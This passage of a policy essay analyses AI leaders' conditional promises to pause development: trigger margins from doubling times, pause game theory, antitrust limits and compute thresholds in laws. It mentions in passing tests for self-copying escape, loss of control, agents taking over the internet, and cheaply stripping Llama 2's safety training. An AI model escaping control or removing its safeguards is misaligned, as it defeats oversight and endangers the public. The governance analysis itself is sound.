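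Karnofsky also acknowledges that testers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. He says the approach suits dangers that come as a few separate catastrophes but handles gradual harms poorly. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and he wants regulators to be stricter than companies would be with themselves. In September 2024, he warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. Two years later, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

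*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post, notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had backed if-then commitments. One reader raised a sharper objection, asking whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and trust that stopping would still be possible there. The objection is fair if the tripwire is placed at the brink. Karnofsky proposes placing it earlier, and we can estimate roughly how much earlier with arithmetic.

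### How far below the danger

If a measure of capability doubles every D months, and people need L months to test a model, agree on the result and act, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. The trigger therefore has to be lower than the dangerous level by at least that factor. With L = 6 and D = 4, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a company that feared models with a time horizon of 1,000 hours would have to set its trigger no higher than about 350 hours.

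Measured doubling times have been getting shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 196.5 days for the whole record since 2019 and 130.8 days for models since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The table shows the factor for each figure.

| Doubling time | L = 3 months | L = 6 months | L = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR, whole record) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
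| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

At the latest rate of improvement, the company that feared 1,000 hours would need a trigger of about 315 hours if it could act within six months, and about 100 hours if it needed a year. Each extra month of argument raises the ratio of the feared level to the trigger by about 21 percent. A vague trigger directly causes this kind of delay, because people who have not agreed beforehand on what counts must do so while the models improve.

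Even the invented company with the carefully written promise could respond late. Its tests are three months apart. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and the company then has 14 days to cut its computing power. In a bad case, the cut would take effect about four months after a model passed 400 hours. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.2 in that time, so the model could already have a successor at about 860 hours.

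The calculation assumes that the trigger is measured accurately and that D stays constant, but neither assumption is safe. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but allowing for the possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons raises the six-month factor from 3.2 to about 7.3. Long horizons are especially hard to measure. Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

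AI may shorten the doubling time, D, while people are still deliberating. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's guess that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 to 1.8 months midway through a six-month delay, the growth factor over the delay would be 5.7 instead of 3.2.

Something like this has already happened to perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, a developer would have used up a margin meant to last six months at the old rate in less than four weeks.

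The factors in the table may be too high. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted, which would mean a longer D and a smaller margin. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*: no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a doubling on any test need not mean that a model has become twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous. The formula is therefore best used to see how much difference a delay makes on a given measure. It can't locate the dangerous level, and a company that set its trigger too low would slow down unnecessarily.

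### What the arguments excuse

Uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous justifies being vague about the level, and perhaps about the test, but not about who decides or what happens next. A company could promise to cut its computing power for 90 days whenever a named outside evaluator judged its models too dangerous to continue. That promise sets no threshold, but everyone would know who decides and what must follow. If anything, naming the evaluator matters more when the level is open, because the evaluator then has more to decide.

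Kaplan's objections to loss as a measure justify using several measures and being able to replace them. A company that takes his objections seriously has good reason to publish a rule for changing its promise. None of the leaders' statements included such a rule.

Amodei's question about the extra time can't be fully answered years ahead, because what researchers should study during a slowdown depends on what the models turn out to be like. That excuses some vagueness about the research plan, but not about how large the slowdown would be or who would call it. The question is also a reason to avoid vague promises, since a leader who can't say what a slowdown is for will struggle to say when it should end.

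Karnofsky mentions people who think the effects of innovation are so hard to predict that weighing costs and benefits in advance is never useful. If they are right, nobody can responsibly specify beforehand what the trigger is, who decides whether it has been met, or what happens next. But nobody can responsibly promise to slow down either, so a leader who holds this view should decline to make the promise.

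Yudkowsky advised people who meant to work on alignment "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it, however inadequate. A leader who thinks it is too early to fix a trigger could likewise publish, twice a year, the level they would choose if they had to choose today. Many of these would be wrong, but readers could see whether the levels kept rising just ahead of the company's next model.

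## Promises that depend on rivals and other countries slowing too

A leader could name the exact capability level at which the company would slow down, but add that it will do so only if everyone else does. This is the most common side condition in AI leaders' statements about slowing down, and the worry behind it is real. A company that slows alone may lose customers, investors and influence, while AI as a whole advances almost as fast as before. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

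### Davos, January 2026

Demis Hassabis gave the clearest yes to a joint pause, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright. He added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came close. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the hypothetical as a pause joined by every company and country. Under either description, Hassabis only had to say what he would favour once everyone else had agreed, not address the harder problem of getting them to agree.

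In a separate session with Hassabis, Dario Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years. Hassabis spoke of five to ten, and Amodei said he preferred that timeline. He then asked why they couldn't slow down to match it. "Well, you could just slow down," said the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

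In January, Amodei saw China as the obstacle, and his remedy was to stop selling it advanced chips. That would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident" he and Hassabis could work out. By July, Hassabis was also describing something narrower than a worldwide pause. Semafor reported that he proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and that the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown" if major risks came to light.

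### Anthropic's June report and the July letter

Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did. According to the report, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the rest had stopped. Anthropic thinks this is harder than checking on nuclear weapons. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a developer that carried on in secret could take the lead. Countries have built verification regimes before, such as the one for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the equipment and the trust took decades.

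*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critique from Fudan University in China, adds that no independent body exists to do the checking. It also points out that eight American technology firms had just agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can see even less.

The critique is harder on Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before publishing the report, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. Fudan University treats the releases as out of line with a call to halt development, but they were consistent with the report, in which Anthropic offered to halt only if others did too. They do show that a conditional promise barely restricts a company until the condition is met. Anthropic's only commitment in the report that didn't depend on its rivals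 was to research and help build the systems for verifying a pause.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at first, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a count from the first evening that put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

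The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they did not specify what capability level would trigger a slowdown or what form it would take. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, since those who disagree about when to act can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "may need". Both have a point, since people signed partly because the wording leaves open when signers would want to slow down.

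OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that "at some point in the future" AI progress may accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it. This leaves the trigger as vague as OpenAI's 2023 essay did, and it calls for the world to act without committing OpenAI to any step on its own.

### What the companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, contains an older and more generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but the Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would therefore stop competing because a rival was ahead, without waiting for its rivals to slow down.

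Amodei's estimate at Davos of one to two years would have fit the Charter's example if OpenAI had accepted the estimate. But OpenAI could answer that Anthropic was no closer than OpenAI itself, or that Anthropic was not the kind of project the Charter meant. The Charter names no outside judge for either question. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition. It came closest to using the clause in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, which he declined. That approach arose from a leadership crisis, though, and press accounts did not link it to a rival being close to AGI.

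Two newer clauses instead let a company relax its safety requirements because of what its rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

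These limits are worth having, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders see the change. But OpenAI itself judges the overall risk, and that test gets easier to pass as rivals become more careless, because a company adds little to a danger that others have already created. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, even if each of the others stayed a little more careful.

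Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an appendix on competitors. That version also withdrew an earlier promise to pause. In the appendix, the company promises at least to match its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and in a close race it could honestly conclude that it isn't. If two companies had the same clause and each believed the other was slightly ahead, both would continue development.

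### A game between two companies

Transformer and Axios both call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, a company's promise to slow down if others do is worth very little without verification. But slightly different payoffs would make it a different game, in which the same promise can be enough without verification.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. Points measure everything their leaders care about, including money and safety. If both slow down, each gets 10 points. If only one races, it takes 6 points of business from the other. The danger from racing also lowers each company's score by 4 points if one races and by 7 if both do. The second racer adds less danger because the first has already put everyone at risk.

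| A's points, B's points | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 12 points by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and they get 3 points each instead of the 10 each they would get if both slowed. Exchanging promises does not help, because each company gains by breaking its own.

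Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a secret racer in time for the other company to resume racing before it loses any business. A cheat who is caught gets 3 points and one who escapes gets 12, for an average of 3q + 12(1 − q), or 12 − 9q. That is less than 10 if q is above 2/9, so inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in four. If racing alone brought in 20 points of business instead of 6, a successful cheat would get 26, and inspectors would have to catch about 70 percent of cheats. Anthropic's remark about inheriting the lead is so important because the more a secret racer stands to win, the better the verification has to be.

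Now suppose that the models are more dangerous but nothing else changes. Each company loses 8 points if one company races and 11 if two do.

| A's points, B's points | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | −4, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, with 10 points against 8. Neither company gains by cheating on a joint slowdown. But if A expects B to race, A still prefers to race, since it would lose 1 point instead of 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Each company needs to be confident that the other will slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A averages 14p − 4 points by slowing and 9p − 1 by racing, so it should slow if p is above 60 percent.

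"I will if you will" can supply that confidence, because a company that believes the promise does best by keeping its own. The promise may not convince a suspicious rival, though, because a company that meant to race would say the same thing. It would still want the other to slow, since it would then get 8 points instead of losing 1. Openly slowing first is more convincing. If A does this, B gets 10 points by following and 8 by racing, so A can predict that B will follow. In the first game the same step would fail, because B would get 12 by racing.

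The difference depends on whether the business a company gains by racing alone outweighs the danger it creates for itself. Leaders can disagree about that danger. If A's leaders put it at 8 points and B's at 4, A may sincerely offer to slow down first, and B will take advantage by racing on. The danger may also grow as models improve, which is a respectable reason for a company to promise a joint slowdown later while refusing one now. That reason holds only if the gain from racing alone doesn't grow just as fast, and a model that could automate research would be worth a great deal to whoever had it first.

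At Davos, Amodei spoke of his competition with Hassabis as if it were the second game, where two people who trust each other can settle the matter, and of competition with China as if it were the first.

### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the July letter with "It is their company. They could just stop." In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause frontier development. According to the news site State of AI, he argued that the danger they had said would make them slow down had arrived, and that continued investment in AI showed nobody had meant to slow down. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and opposes strict regulation, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it" (Constantin,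 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The companies first reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause immediately but would mainly change who was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. China makes the problem worse because American companies can't bind Chinese ones. The economist Christian Catalini asked the letter's signers, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Axios reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China, where freely downloadable models are closing the gap.

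In the game's terms, Sinofsky is right if each extra racer adds more danger than it can win in business. Suppose the danger from two racers took 16 points from each company in the second game instead of 11. A company facing a racing rival would then lose 6 points overall by racing and only 4 by slowing, so it should slow whatever the rival does. Someone who expects the next model to escape its makers' control should see the choice this way, since a company would gain nothing by being the first to lose control, but someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that a careful company can reduce it by staying ahead, will see it differently.

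The reply about China is therefore a good reason not to stop for years while rivals continue, but a weaker reason for refusing to name any level of danger at which the company would stop alone. OpenAI has shown that a company can pause alone for a while. According to Axios, Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company did not wait for Anthropic or China to do the same.

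### The antitrust problem

Sacks told the companies to agree among themselves, but such an agreement may be illegal under American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could put a joint pause in that group. Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

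Felstead applies this to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. A company that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. The risk is higher if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, and highest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

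This makes the first game harder to solve than the second, because a company can't simply slow openly by its own decision and let its rivals follow. It needs the binding, verified arrangement that carries the greatest legal risk. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a pacing framework "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". That design is sensible for the first game, but it is close to the kind Felstead would expect a company's lawyers to advise against.

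Even the companies' public statements soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July letter but happened mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed.

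Like Sinofsky, the plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei's essay had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before starting work. Sacks, however, told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be a cleaner solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers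 it the least likely one in the near term.

A company can decide alone which capability level it considers dangerous, publish it, and say what it will do if AI reaches that level. Antitrust law is a good reason to avoid signing a pact with competitors, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave the capability level out of its own promise.

### When both conditions must hold

Many leaders in effect promise to slow down once AI is capable enough, provided that others slow down too. Their companies don't have to slow down until both conditions are met at the same time, and either can remain unmet indefinitely.

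A promise to slow down only if rivals do too is circular. If company A will slow when B does, and B will slow when A does, both can race forever without breaking their word. A vague trigger makes this worse, because the companies must also agree that the time to slow has come. Suppose each of five frontier developers has a 70 percent chance of concluding from the available evidence that models are now capable enough to trigger a slowdown. If they judge independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The true chance would probably be higher, because they would see much of the same evidence and influence one another, but a single holdout would still release the other four from their promises.

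Each gap also gives people an excuse not to fix the other. As long as nobody can verify a joint slowdown, no company has to decide whether its models have reached the level, so there is little pressure to define it. Governments have little reason to pay for verification if no company will say how close the level is. Even if the leading companies agree, the word "others" can keep the promise from taking effect, because a new developer can always appear in another country.

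A company could avoid waiting for its rivals to move first by separating the two conditions in its promise. It could promise to slow down for 90 days when an operational trigger occurs, whatever anyone else does, and to continue beyond that only if named rivals have begun to slow by a set date. The company would risk 90 days of its lead. Rivals that would rather slow down together than race would have good reason to follow, and the company would find out within three months if they preferred to keep racing.

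## Support for regulation above a future threshold

A law that binds every developer in a country removes much of the worry about domestic rivals. It also has to settle questions that AI leaders' promises usually leave open, because companies can't comply without knowing whether the law applies to them. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a law of this kind but didn't specify the threshold above which it would apply. Legislators have since specified one more than once, and the companies have had to say whether they support the resulting legislation.

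### The licence Altman asked for

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness, including Altman, for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results, including a model's percentage score on particular questions.

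This proposal was more complete than any of Altman's later remarks about slowing down. It included a judge, a kind of measurement and a consequence, but no threshold that would trigger regulation. Senator Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would have to define what it covered, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he considered harder to write but more accurate, and he left the senators to choose them. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman offered to write to his office later. After Ossoff pressed him, Altman suggested a model that could influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, or one that could help create new biological agents.

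Altman's first example would have covered OpenAI's own products. A few minutes later, he told Ossoff that existing systems "do have the capability to influence in obvious and in very nuanced ways". Yet he had already told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for the models that existed then. He was answering on the spot, so the example shouldn't be judged too strictly. But it suggests one reason a company might prefer to leave a threshold undefined, since even a casual attempt to define one covered models that OpenAI was already selling.

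Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a worldwide version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They described an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any effort above a certain "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, which would be a slowdown. They gave no figure for the threshold or the yearly limit.

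In 2023, OpenAI supported strict regulation of AI models above a certain threshold, but did not say where that threshold was. It was more definite about models below the threshold, which it wanted to keep free of licences and audits. OpenAI thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and its position called for only light regulation of everything it was then selling.

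### Why lawmakers counted computing power

Altman preferred thresholds based on capabilities, but lawmakers mostly chose computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives the two best-known figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth as many. A company training a model on 10,000 chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second would cross the European threshold after about 12 days and the American one after about 116.

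A threshold based on computing power can impose duties before training starts, because a developer can calculate the total in advance. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities until at least part of the model exists. People with the same records should also agree on whether a model has crossed the computing threshold, which makes it an operational trigger.

But the threshold measures computing power, which is only loosely connected to danger. Toh and Jain call computing power a coarse measure whose relationship to capability changes as training methods improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves every year. After about 3.3 years, developers could use 10^25 operations to build a model that would once have taken 10^26. The law would then miss models with the capabilities it was meant to cover. At the hearing, Altman had said he expected the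 threshold to come down as developers found more efficient methods.

Measuring the computing power used in training also misses much of what happens afterward. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one only answers questions and the other acts on its own for long periods. People can also remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. They conclude that computing power should set only a minimum level of scrutiny, and that tests for dangerous capabilities should decide which models face the strictest rules. This seems the best use of computing power as a measure, because a crude measure does less harm if it only determines which models need testing.

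### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have to test whether these models could enable mass-casualty events, highly damaging cyberattacks or the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They would also have to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The final version barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable such harm.

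The bill required less than Altman had proposed. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 anyway. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but wanted the federal government to set the rules (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would be bad for innovation. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He did not object to the threshold or argue that models were still too weak to need such rules.

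Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, because Kwon objected to the enforcement powers that the bill gave to state agencies. The preference for federal rules was not new, since Altman had made his 2023 request to the US Senate, and a company can consistently want a national licence and oppose a state law. But the bills in Congress that Kwon endorsed make this explanation less convincing. By his description, they would support the government's new AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and strengthen the AI workforce, none of which amounts to a licence.

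Anthropic (2024) came closer to support, promising in a letter of 23 July to back the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, because the state could have sued a company for large penalties over inadequate precautions when nobody knew which precautions worked. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months refining the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. It proposed that companies publish their protocols, tell the truth about them, and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

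Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations and $100 million as a starting threshold. It wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models as people learned more about the risks. It did not propose a power to lower the threshold, although a lower one would be needed as training became more efficient.

The legislature adopted many of these changes, and on 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". He added that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars could make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. This trigger was vague, but Amodei did give a rough date for reconsidering stricter regulation.

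Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that it would "rely on standards that do not exist" and jeopardise the open models that start-ups build on. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, was the clearest supporter among the heads of these companies. He called it a tough decision but thought California "should probably pass" the bill because of the risk to the public, Fortune (2024) reported.

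Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September and objected to its threshold. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, had made a similar argument at the 2023 hearing, where she called on Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

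His first point is right about what computing power fails to capture, but it is a weak reason for a veto. A bill that covers large models does not reduce regulation of small ones, and the veto left both without these rules. A year later, he signed a law that again used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 is a fair test of OpenAI's 2023 position because the bill set a threshold and required less of developers above it than a licence would. OpenAI opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to where the threshold was set. Anthropic and Meta were mainly worried about what developers above the threshold would have to do and who could punish them.

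### From licensing to transparency

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on competition in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that this time he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", because he wanted the United States to keep winning. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, writes that the executives at the hearing urged a hands-off approach, a notable shift in stance for Altman and some others.

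Altman's positions were technically consistent, because he had reserved licensing for systems closer to AGI and never said when that stage would begin. But models had become much more capable in those two years, and he was now stressing the drawbacks of regulation instead of the need for it. Someone who had taken his 2023 testimony as a conditional promise would have expected his support for licensing to grow as AGI came closer.

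After SB 1047, California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which focused on transparency. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. It still preferred federal rules, but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Kwon had used the same preference as a reason to oppose a state law. Amodei has since written that Anthropic also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. He classes both as transparency legislation.

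SB 53 was easy for Anthropic to support because it closely resembled the company's July 2024 proposal, under which companies would publish their safety policies but decide what to put in them. Anthropic had already published such a policy, so the law would burden it relatively little and would bind rivals that had been less open. OpenAI later published a framework to comply with SB 53, but that isn't evidence that it supported the law.

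### What the laws require of a safety framework

SB 53 requires the largest developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no capability level at which a developer must stop, so a developer has a legal duty to pause only if its own framework promises to. It can also change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

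A company may therefore face less legal risk if it promises less. A vague promise is also harder to enforce than a precise one, because the state would have to prove that the company broke it. However, SB 53 makes a clear promise more credible, because a company that breaks one risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within a limit that they largely define themselves, in advance. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse.

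| Law | Threshold in training operations | Main duty above it | Does it require a company to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10^26 | Report to the government | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risk | If the risk is unacceptable, or the Commission intervenes |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, and a cost over $100 million | Adopt a safety protocol | It barred release, and use beyond training and testing, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
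| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a framework and follow it | Only if the company's framework does |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both California and the EU, leaves it a lot of discretion. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the risk is still unacceptable after safeguards, OpenAI does not release the model until it has done more to reduce the risk. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes test results, expert opinion and sometimes outside evaluations. The framework allows continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't expressly commit OpenAI to stopping training when the risk is too high.

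OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May and kept it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own capability thresholds and some practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI reasonably explains that it has two documents because the legal definitions of severe risk differ from its own. California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may carry no more legal force than before.

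### Binding rules and improvised ones

In June 2026 Amodei called for much stronger regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

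This is close to what Altman asked for in 2023, and it includes enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic resisted in 2024. Amodei explains the change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong ones. He says Anthropic saw this happen with its own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the effort while larger risks went unlisted. He describes transparency as a way to gather evidence for better laws. He believes that evidence now exists, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities convinced him that AI had become a matter of national security.

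He made the proposal 22 months after he suggested in his 2024 letter that prescriptive rules might suit the industry in two to three years, so the timing matches quite well. His reason had changed somewhat, since in 2024 he was waiting for companies to learn which safety practices worked, and in 2026 he argued mainly that the dangers had appeared. Still, he changed his position in the direction he had predicted, gave his evidence and asked for a rule that would bind his own company. Among these leaders, he is the best example of support for regulation growing as models became more capable.

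Amodei's proposal still doesn't specify how much computing power would bring a model under the law, or how much risk would be unacceptable. Because testing comes first, these omissions matter less than they would in a company's promise, and lawmakers could use an existing number for the computing threshold. But without a risk threshold, much depends on the official who decides what is unacceptable. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and he returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation.

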